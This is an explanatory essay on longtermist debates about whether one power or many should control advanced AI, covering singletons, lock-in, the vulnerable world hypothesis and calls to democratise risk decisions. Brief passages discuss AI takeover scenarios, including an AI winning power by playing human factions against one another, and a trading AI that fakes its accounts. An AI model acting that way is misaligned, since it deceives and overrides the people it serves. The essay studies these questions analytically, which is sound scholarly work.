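# From a benevolent singleton to distributed power: how longtermists changed their minds about who should control advanced AI

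## Longtermism, existential risk and the idea of a singleton

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents come largely from academic philosophy and from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them expect advanced artificial intelligence to shape the far future more than any other technology, which raises the question of who should control it. In the 2000s and 2010s, some of longtermism's founders, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a single controlling power might be the safest arrangement. From 2021, a growing number of writers in and around the same community came to see such a power as one of the greatest dangers. Both groups use the same few terms, many of which Bostrom coined.

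### Losing the future without dying out

Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be enormously many of them, and that present choices can predictably affect how their lives go. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) calculates how many future people there could be if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at any time. The total is 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of losing all of them by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Readers who doubt either assumption can discount the figure, but Bostrom also gives reasons to reduce existential risk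 that do not depend on it, such as loyalty to human history as a project that the generations share.

He also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit that involves less arithmetic. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the second would also end human history, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be only a tiny fraction of that history.

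An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second kind matters more to the dispute about AI and power. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) compares it to severe brain injury or life imprisonment, which leave a person alive but take away the life they hoped to lead. In a later paper, Bostrom listed three ways this could happen to humanity: civilisation might permanently stop developing, it might reach full technological power but use it badly in a way nobody can correct, or it might use that power well at first and later be ruined.

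A permanent world tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it fed and housed everybody. Bostrom concedes that whether it is one depends partly on a value judgement. In his scheme, political unity could either cause or prevent an existential catastrophe. A stable global regime might block new technology for ever, leaving humanity to stagnate, but a humanity that splintered into rival factions might miss its last chance to unite, and then decay through war and wasteful competition.

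### Three terms from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable human. One practical test is whether software can do remote jobs completely, according to the unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humans living alongside such a machine to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

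Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what those who build or direct it intend. A trading program is misaligned if its owner asks for lawful profits and it learns to fake its accounts, but a program that faithfully helps a swindler cheat is aligned in this sense. Solving alignment would therefore remove the danger of machines that act against everyone, but would leave open whose intentions the machines carry out.

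### What counts as a singleton

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied it to any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach.

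Bostrom left the form of the agency open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. He even allowed for a singleton with no ruler, based on a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and punish breaches, everyone else has a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. If it is detailed enough to steer the whole world's conduct towards common goals, the code and its followers together make up the single agency.

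A singleton does not have to run people's lives. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its goals through elected representatives. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise stay almost invisible. The entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. A dictatorship is therefore only one possible form of singleton. The *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, adds that a singleton might destroy the civilisation beneath it when it came to power.

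All of Bostrom's cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that every party wants to stop but none can stop alone. Because the concept is so broad, an argument that the world needs some agency with that ability supports a world republic and a tyranny equally well. Recommending a particular company, government or machine requires a further argument about that candidate and how it would come to fill the role.

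### Getting ahead and staying there

A singleton could form by consent or through a lead in technology. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could speed up the next such attempt. A technological lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world if it chooses is called a decisive strategic advantage. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

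Clear historical examples are scarce. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and a few more ruined cities might not have stopped it. The first participant also offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to epidemics and local allies. About five years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that an AI might well win the same way, by setting human factions against one another and advising one of them.

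Grace noted that even if the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, any small group inside it would have found that hard to do. A government needs many people to carry out its plans, and they can refuse. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, illustrates this dependence with two examples. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Hadshar worries that AI workers could replace most of them. A handful of people might then have the kind of advantage the United States had in 1945.

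An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton by using its lead to stop others from catching up, and that singleton might last. But the advantage does not always lead to one. For a time, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it did not use the bomb to subdue everyone else.

Lock-in is a state in which one set of rulers or values becomes practically impossible to change. Past rulers could not achieve it for long because they died, could not fix their successors' beliefs, and relied on officials with ambitions of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would remove these limits. Error-correcting digital storage, with copies in many places, would preserve a set of values without loss, and AI systems would do an institution's work without competing ambitions. If the institution also had uncontested military and economic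 dominance, it could easily monitor anyone who might build a rival. They conclude that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill spells out how this might go in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

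1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident can destroy it.
4. As the AGIs that oversee compliance learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still hold to their first goals.

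MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. He also gives the darker example of Stalin, who could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able in the 1950s to upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI that closely imitated him. Without outside interference, that regime might never have ended.

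These arguments rest on premises that may be false. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment, and they claim only that lock-in is feasible, leaving aside how many people would want it. A commenter under their summary argued that a flaw in a civilisation's own reasoning might lead it away from the values it had tried to fix, and it is hard to see how anyone would design a filter to catch every such error. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objected that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. His objection to the word is fair, but it does little to reduce the worry, since Bostrom counted his 10¹⁶ lives over that same billion years.

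Lock-in need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues observe that liberal democracy may need some stability of this kind to survive in the long run. But they also count stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk. Together, these points explain why longtermists care who holds power when AI arrives. As long as every regime eventually gave way to another, a longtermist could reasonably expect the difference between a good ruler and a bad one to fade over the centuries. If AGI makes rule durable, the values of whoever holds power at that moment could shape everything afterwards. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill guesses that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, and that most of this will come from things other than extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is a personal judgement,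 but it implies that who rules matters about as much as whether anyone survives.

### Building, using and deciding

When longtermists argue about concentrating or spreading power over AI, they may mean the power to build the most advanced systems, to use them, or to set the rules for both. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) drew much the same distinction in *Democratising AI* after noticing that companies used "AI democratisation" for quite different aims. They also listed a fourth thing that can be shared, the profits.

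Anyone could download Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI, run it on an ordinary consumer graphics chip and modify it. Both use and further development therefore spread widely, but the decision to release the model in this form remained with one company. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive, defended the policy by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was justifying open release as a way to disperse control, and did not address in that defence who should make such a weighty decision.

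On Seger and colleagues' account, restricting access to AI can be democratic, because the value of wide access depends on whether the people it affects would choose it. For example, an AI tool for drug discovery can also find new toxins for chemical weapons, and few people besides pharmaceutical researchers need to operate it. A public that understood the risk might vote to license a small number of users and share the medicines with everyone. Such restrictions can fail, however. Meta restricted the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, but someone leaked them to the public a week later.

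Wealth can spread while a few people keep control over major decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America in which people keep voting and getting richer while a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy, steers investment and shapes public opinion.

The number of actors building advanced AI does not determine how many control it. A single project could answer to a parliament or an alliance of states, and ten competing companies could answer to nobody. Some longtermists have nonetheless hoped that one actor would both build and control advanced AI, at least long enough to carry out a "pivotal act", a single deliberate step that removes the danger of anyone else building a catastrophic AI.

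Bostrom, who thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, named the main objection in his 2005 note. When a state goes bad, other states can overtake or invade it, and its people can flee to them or copy their example. None of these remedies would be available if a singleton went bad, and the whole civilisation would go bad with it. A world of many independent powers keeps the remedies but may be unable to stop an arms race that kills everyone. Longtermists came to disagree about whether one trusted controller would solve that problem or be the greater danger.

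## The case for a single controlling power and its early critics, to 2019

Bostrom predicted that a singleton will probably form, but he usually treated whether anyone should try to create one as a separate question. His forecast rests partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and later to regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one agency at the top. He thought better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography might make a strongly centralised one harder. His case for wanting a singleton starts from problems that independent powers may fail to solve even if they fully understand them.

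### An arms race in numbers

In *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom gives four examples of such problems. Rival powers may build weapons that destroy them all. They may rush to colonise space and burn up its resources on the way, as Hanson predicted in a 1998 model. One state or small group may get a decisive technology first and use it against everyone else. Evolution may also take humanity in a direction that nobody wants.

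The arms race is the easiest example to work through. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon, and each gives the possible outcomes the following invented scores.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 10 |
| **A builds** | A 10, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B holds back, A scores 10 by building and 8 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 3 by building and 1 by holding back. So A scores higher by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and score 3, although both would have scored 8 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because it changes none of the scores.

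A singleton can change the payoffs. Suppose it inspects both states and fines any state it catches building 5 points. Building always gains a state 2 points in this example, so an expected fine of more than 2 points would deter it, which means inspectors must catch more than 40 per cent of violations. If they catch only 30 per cent, the expected fine is 1.5 points and the race resumes. The singleton needs to be able to see inside both states and be strong enough to punish either.

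An agency with those powers might also abuse them. Suppose a good singleton gives each state 8 points and a bad one gives each nothing. The singleton is then a better bet than the arms race only if its chance of being good is above 37.5 per cent. If a bad one instead gives each state minus 10, that chance must be above 72 per cent.

Real states can also do better than this example suggests. They deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats can expect retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed some limits on their arsenals without any power above them. Bostrom also acknowledged that a singleton might add a wasteful layer of bureaucracy, and that trying to impose one by force on strong rivals could cause the very war it was supposed to prevent. His note gives a reason to favour a singleton "of a good type", but no method for ensuring that it is good.

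### When competition removes what people value

The evolutionary argument is less familiar. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) challenged the assumption that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He asked what might happen once people could upload their minds by scanning their brains in enough detail to run them as computer programs.

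In his first scenario, uploaded people buy more and more of their mental abilities from outside firms. One module does their arithmetic, another handles language, and eventually a third makes their personal decisions. More efficient competitors displace those who insist on doing their own thinking. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone to compete.

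Bostrom thinks modern prosperity hides this danger. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which depends on people wanting fewer children than they could support and on children taking about 15 years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and a population of uploads might double in days. Income per head would then fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves, and those who spent anything on leisure would be at a disadvantage.

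Over a long period, a small disadvantage in growth can leave a power with almost none of the total wealth. Suppose two equally rich powers differ only in that one pays for art and leisure and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years the first holds less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth. Bostrom would object to this outcome because the faster power has used resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. Some people would be happy with it, since the first power is also about 20,000 times richer than when it started. The argument therefore has most force for people who care about the total amount of good in the future, as many longtermists do.

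Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising, but some people alive now would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and it is hard to see an ethical way to remove them. The other is to change what evolution rewards, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that keep their capacity for enjoyment. A single state could do this at home, but it would grow more slowly than rivals that did not, and selection would resume between states. Only a singleton, a power with no outside competitors, could sustain the policy and so protect the kinds of life he values.

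The conclusion is conditional. He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that the bad scenarios are the default. He adds that even if they are, what to promote now is a separate question, since a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### How one AI project might pull ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a route to a singleton that needs nobody's consent. He models the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At first, people supply the effort. Past a certain point the machine supplies most of it, so each improvement speeds up the next. If the difficulty stays constant while the effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in the same proportion, it grows at a constant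 rate.

Whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with the gap between competitors. If the transition takes a week and the closest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it takes decades, rivals have time to catch up, and the result is probably multipolar, with several powers at the top. Bostrom thought that an AI with a decisive lead would be more likely to use it than the United States was to use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. A government may hesitate because it doubts that it would win, fears the consequences or cannot agree internally, and a superintelligence might have fewer of these problems.

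This part of the book is a forecast. In his recommendations, Bostrom asked for cooperation between projects, partly because developers in a close race have reason to skimp on safety. He also proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A single project could meet that standard, but the standard does not require a single project or give any project the right to seize the lead.

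Hanson had already disputed the forecast in late 2008, in a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could improve its own design might go from near powerlessness to overwhelming power inside one laboratory. Hanson put the chance of this happening suddenly, with a single hand-coded system, at less than 1 per cent. He understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

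Hanson, an economist, pointed out that farming and then industry greatly increased the rate of economic growth, and that both spread to other places. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements that people copy, sell and combine, so a self-improving AI relying largely on its own improvements would have to outpace a whole world of competitors who trade theirs. Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. Seemingly modest changes in the brain gave humans a vast advantage over chimpanzees, who got no share of it through trade.

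The two men disagreed about whether knowledge would leak out of the leading project faster than that project could pull ahead. Neither analogy settles this, because firms usually leak knowledge, but no firm has ever had a product that could do its own research. Hanson's position also allows for power to concentrate more slowly, since a company can come to dominate an industry over ten years without a sudden leap.

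K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the institute Bostrom directed, questions the idea of a single machine. Bostrom had cited Drexler's early work on nanotechnology when he first explained how a technical breakthrough could produce a singleton. Drexler observes that AI development is a collection of tasks, such as writing code, designing chips and testing results. Developers can automate these one at a time, so the whole industry improves faster without any one system improving itself. In his account, the result is a wide range of specialised services, including services that create new ones. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, although none would need long-term goals of its own. Drexler argues that a world that already had such services could use them to defend itself if a rogue superintelligence appeared later.

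If Drexler is right, an AI is much less likely to become a singleton. But customers may still prefer one system that plans and acts by itself to a bundle of services they must coordinate, and competition would then push developers towards the agents he hoped to avoid. His model is less reassuring about human rulers, because one company or government could own most of the services, and tools without goals of their own would serve it well.

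### Whose wishes the controller would serve

If one machine ends up in control, its goals matter more than anything else about it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that its makers should give it the first task of working out what humanity would want, instead of trying to write down its goals themselves.

He explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew the facts, which here is box B.

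Yudkowsky then applies the idea to all of humanity. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would have to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

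The proposal covers only the machine's starting program, which Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic". Once the machine had a fair estimate of humanity's wishes, it could be replaced, if those wishes called for it, with a different machine, a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. Yudkowsky therefore thought the scheme had a built-in way out. MacAskill's imagined regime does almost the reverse, repeatedly reloading an AGI to enforce the constitution as first written. Yudkowsky wanted to leave room for moral progress because earlier generations had treated slavery as normal, and people today probably accept practices that will horrify their descendants. He also thought that the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no more say than anyone else.

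Yudkowsky was frank about the difficulties. He revised part of the plan within two days of writing it, said he might abandon it in 2005, and warned that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. He also recognised that the programmers' choice of starting point would greatly affect everyone. People could not easily check the result either, since by his own account a sufficiently distant volition might be incomprehensible to the person it belongs to.

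He did not think that human rulers could claim the same authority. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred is protesting. People are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection, and they are too ready to interfere for others' good. The proposal therefore does not entitle a government or company that builds AGI first to rule as it thinks best. However, Yudkowsky assumed that one careful team would finish before anyone else built something dangerous, and that team would then have to give up the chance to rule. He described what a trustworthy team would do, but his scheme has no way to ensure that the team that finishes first is trustworthy.

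### World government as a road to lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan feared a single controlling power more than most of the problems it was supposed to solve. He made his case in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), published in a volume that Bostrom himself edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. He notes that these governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. A regime that wanted only to last could presumably be much less bloody.

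Caplan remarked in a preview of the chapter for the economics site Econlib (2005) that the best thing about past totalitarian regimes is that most of them were brief. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently brief or had been so by accident. In these examples change came from a leader's death or from foreign armies, and a future regime might face neither.

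80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes the developments that worried Caplan. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no freer country to compare it with. New technology could improve surveillance, help rulers shape behaviour, and lengthen their lives so that succession crises became rarer. Bostrom had also listed the loss of outside examples among a singleton's dangers, but Caplan gave it much more weight.

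He also estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that the figures involved guesswork, and 80,000 Hours considers the true risk much lower than 5 per cent.

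The jump to 25 per cent does not measure the risk of founding a world government peacefully, because the estimate includes cases in which a totalitarian power conquers every other country. Still, a one-in-four chance of tyranny would make the choice between a singleton and the race close in the arms-race example. If a good singleton is worth 8 points to each state and a bad one minus 10, the singleton averages 3.5, against 3 for the arms race. The averages are equal when a bad singleton is worth minus 12. Anyone who thinks a thousand-year tyranny is worse than that should prefer the race, unless they also think the race could end in extinction.

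Caplan argued against people who turn to world government to deal with other global threats. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, addressed readers who like globalisation and might expect to like world government too. He argued that people can now leave a badly run country but could not "vote with their feet" against a world government. He added that voters already know too little about national policy and would be even less able to supervise a world government. He also denied that the world's problems require one.

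### The urn of inventions

Bostrom made his fullest case for stronger central power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes to luck the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one.

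He illustrates a black ball by imagining that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If the United States government believed Szilard and banned nuclear physics, students and professors would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would find the secret independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes, but pieces of glass would be lying around for years. The story ends either with people abandoning the cities and living under harsh surveillance or, worse, with society collapsing until nobody can assemble a bomb.

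The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, no state can watch its citizens closely enough to stop every determined individual, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

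He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different responses.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
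| 2b | Very many people each do slight harm, and it adds up | Global warming several times as severe | Global governance to make states act |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before use |

A race to build superintelligence could be a case of type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

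Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He expects little from making people kinder. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from type 1 by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a technology would need one such person or thousands. He is no more hopeful about type 2b, because many people would probably do something slightly harmful to the world for a gain of less than 1 per cent of their income.

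The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million, or over 7,000 people worldwide, would be willing to commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Policing would do little about type 2a vulnerabilities, where states are the danger, and Bostrom argues that only effective global governance could reliably restrain them.

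Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. The nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament, although everyone understood the danger. If anyone could make a biological weapon by following a blog post, there might be only hours of warning. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, but concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". Technical safeguards might reduce that risk, for instance by making the system work only when several independent bodies agree.

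He warns that surveillance could protect despots and make everyone else more timid, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good. He says he has left out most of the arguments against these measures because they are already well known, and he doesn't judge whether the measures would be justified overall. He argues that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen policing and global governance. The strength of that reason, he adds, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He never gives that probability, so his argument doesn't establish how much surveillance would be justified.

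Still, this is the closest Bostrom came in these years to recommending a single dominant power. He writes that the hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even if this were not fully legitimate. He allows that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons. Critics could reasonably ask what would restrain such a superpower afterwards. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized this body of work in 2021, and by 2025 Bostrom himself was proposing that investors worldwide should be able to own shares in the companies developing AGI.

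Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, replied to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. He was sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and he warned against relying too heavily on governance. The evidence about growing vulnerability is thin on both sides. Humanity has survived every invention so far, but that would also be true if the first catastrophic one were still to come. Hanson's warning about governance is harder to dismiss, because a global surveillance system can itself fail disastrously, and Bostrom's urn of possible inventions includes institutional designs as well as machines.

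### A company's promise

OpenAI, a company trying to build AGI, addressed the same worry in its charter of April 2018. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

The charter also contains a promise that could reduce the number of leading projects. OpenAI said it feared a late race towards AGI with no time for safety precautions, so if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

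These promises are compatible, since one project could build AGI while many people benefit from it and have a say in its use. But OpenAI did not define "unduly", and the charter named no outside body to judge whether the company was keeping its promises.

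## The call to democratise decisions about existential risk, 2021 to 2023

Caplan and Hanson had warned about what a controlling power might do once it existed. In December 2021, two existential risk researchers asked why a small group of scholars should recommend such powers on everyone else's behalf. They were Carla Zoe Cremer, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), argued that ordinary people should help decide which risks humanity takes and what it gives up to avoid others.

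### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp use the name "techno-utopian approach" for the combination of three beliefs on which, they say, Bostrom and others founded the field. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living beyond present human limits, for instance with modified bodies or as digital minds. Total utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists hold not only that the far future is a key moral priority, but also that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on it, even if people alive now lose out.

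These beliefs support one another because a technologically advanced future could contain far more happy lives than the 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's Earth-bound calculation, which makes even a tiny cut in existential risk look more valuable. Cremer and Kemp think expected value, an outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is a useful tool, but they distrust it here because nobody knows the probabilities. Anyone who always follows the largest expected value can also fall for "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claiming to be a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. Researchers usually avoid this problem by saying that the risk from AI is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp reply that this does not tell anyone what to do about risks that are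 tiny.

Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under this definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but so would humanity living sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years without major new technology. They suspect that most people would find it strange to group the two together.

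Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had tried to avoid building in such values. In *The Precipice* (2020) he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. Beyond that, people disagree, and a transhumanist may see a halt to technology as a disaster while others would welcome it.

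Some readers of the paper's drafts denied that the techno-utopian approach existed, or that it dominated the field. Cremer and Kemp present it as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers fit to different degrees. In May 2021 they counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, compared with 24 for one of the few papers that propose an alternative framework. The count supports their claim that Bostrom's definition was dominant, but people can cite a definition without accepting all three of the approach's beliefs.

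### Few people, large decisions

Cremer and Kemp cite surveys to support their claim that the approach is unrepresentative. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Most researchers on existential risk worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors paid for much of their work. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, although not all of this concerned existential risk.

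These figures show that the field was narrow, but they give little evidence of what the public thinks of the far future. Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys on this, and describe the techno-utopian vision only as "likely" to be rare. They also state that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. They worry that researchers who rely on a single view will misjudge risks if it is wrong, and that these researchers have begun to influence governments. As prime minister, Boris Johnson had cited Ord, and a report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk.

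Cremer and Kemp use AI as an example of how values shape advice. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on aligned AGI rather than delaying AGI, stopping it or placing it under democratic control. They attribute this choice either to a belief that nobody can stop technology or to a wish to have it. They note that researchers in the same field were much more willing to call for bans on dangerous biological experiments.

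### What fear allows governments to do

Trying to prevent a catastrophe can also cause harm. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts this danger as part of the risk, and Cremer and Kemp say that existential risk researchers had neglected it.

Governments take emergency powers to protect existing institutions, and often use them to change those institutions. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". They expect the threat of human extinction to make it worse, because greater fear makes it easier to justify expanding governments' powers.

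Nuclear weapons are their closest precedent. The United States responded to the threat of sudden war by giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also expanded secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which weakened democratic control without clearly slowing the spread of the weapons. The example shows that an existential threat can erode democracy in one area for decades. It is weaker evidence that such threats lead to dictatorship, because Americans continued to elect their presidents.

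They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. But governments that rely on emergency powers may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons, so the study does not show that the powers caused the deaths.

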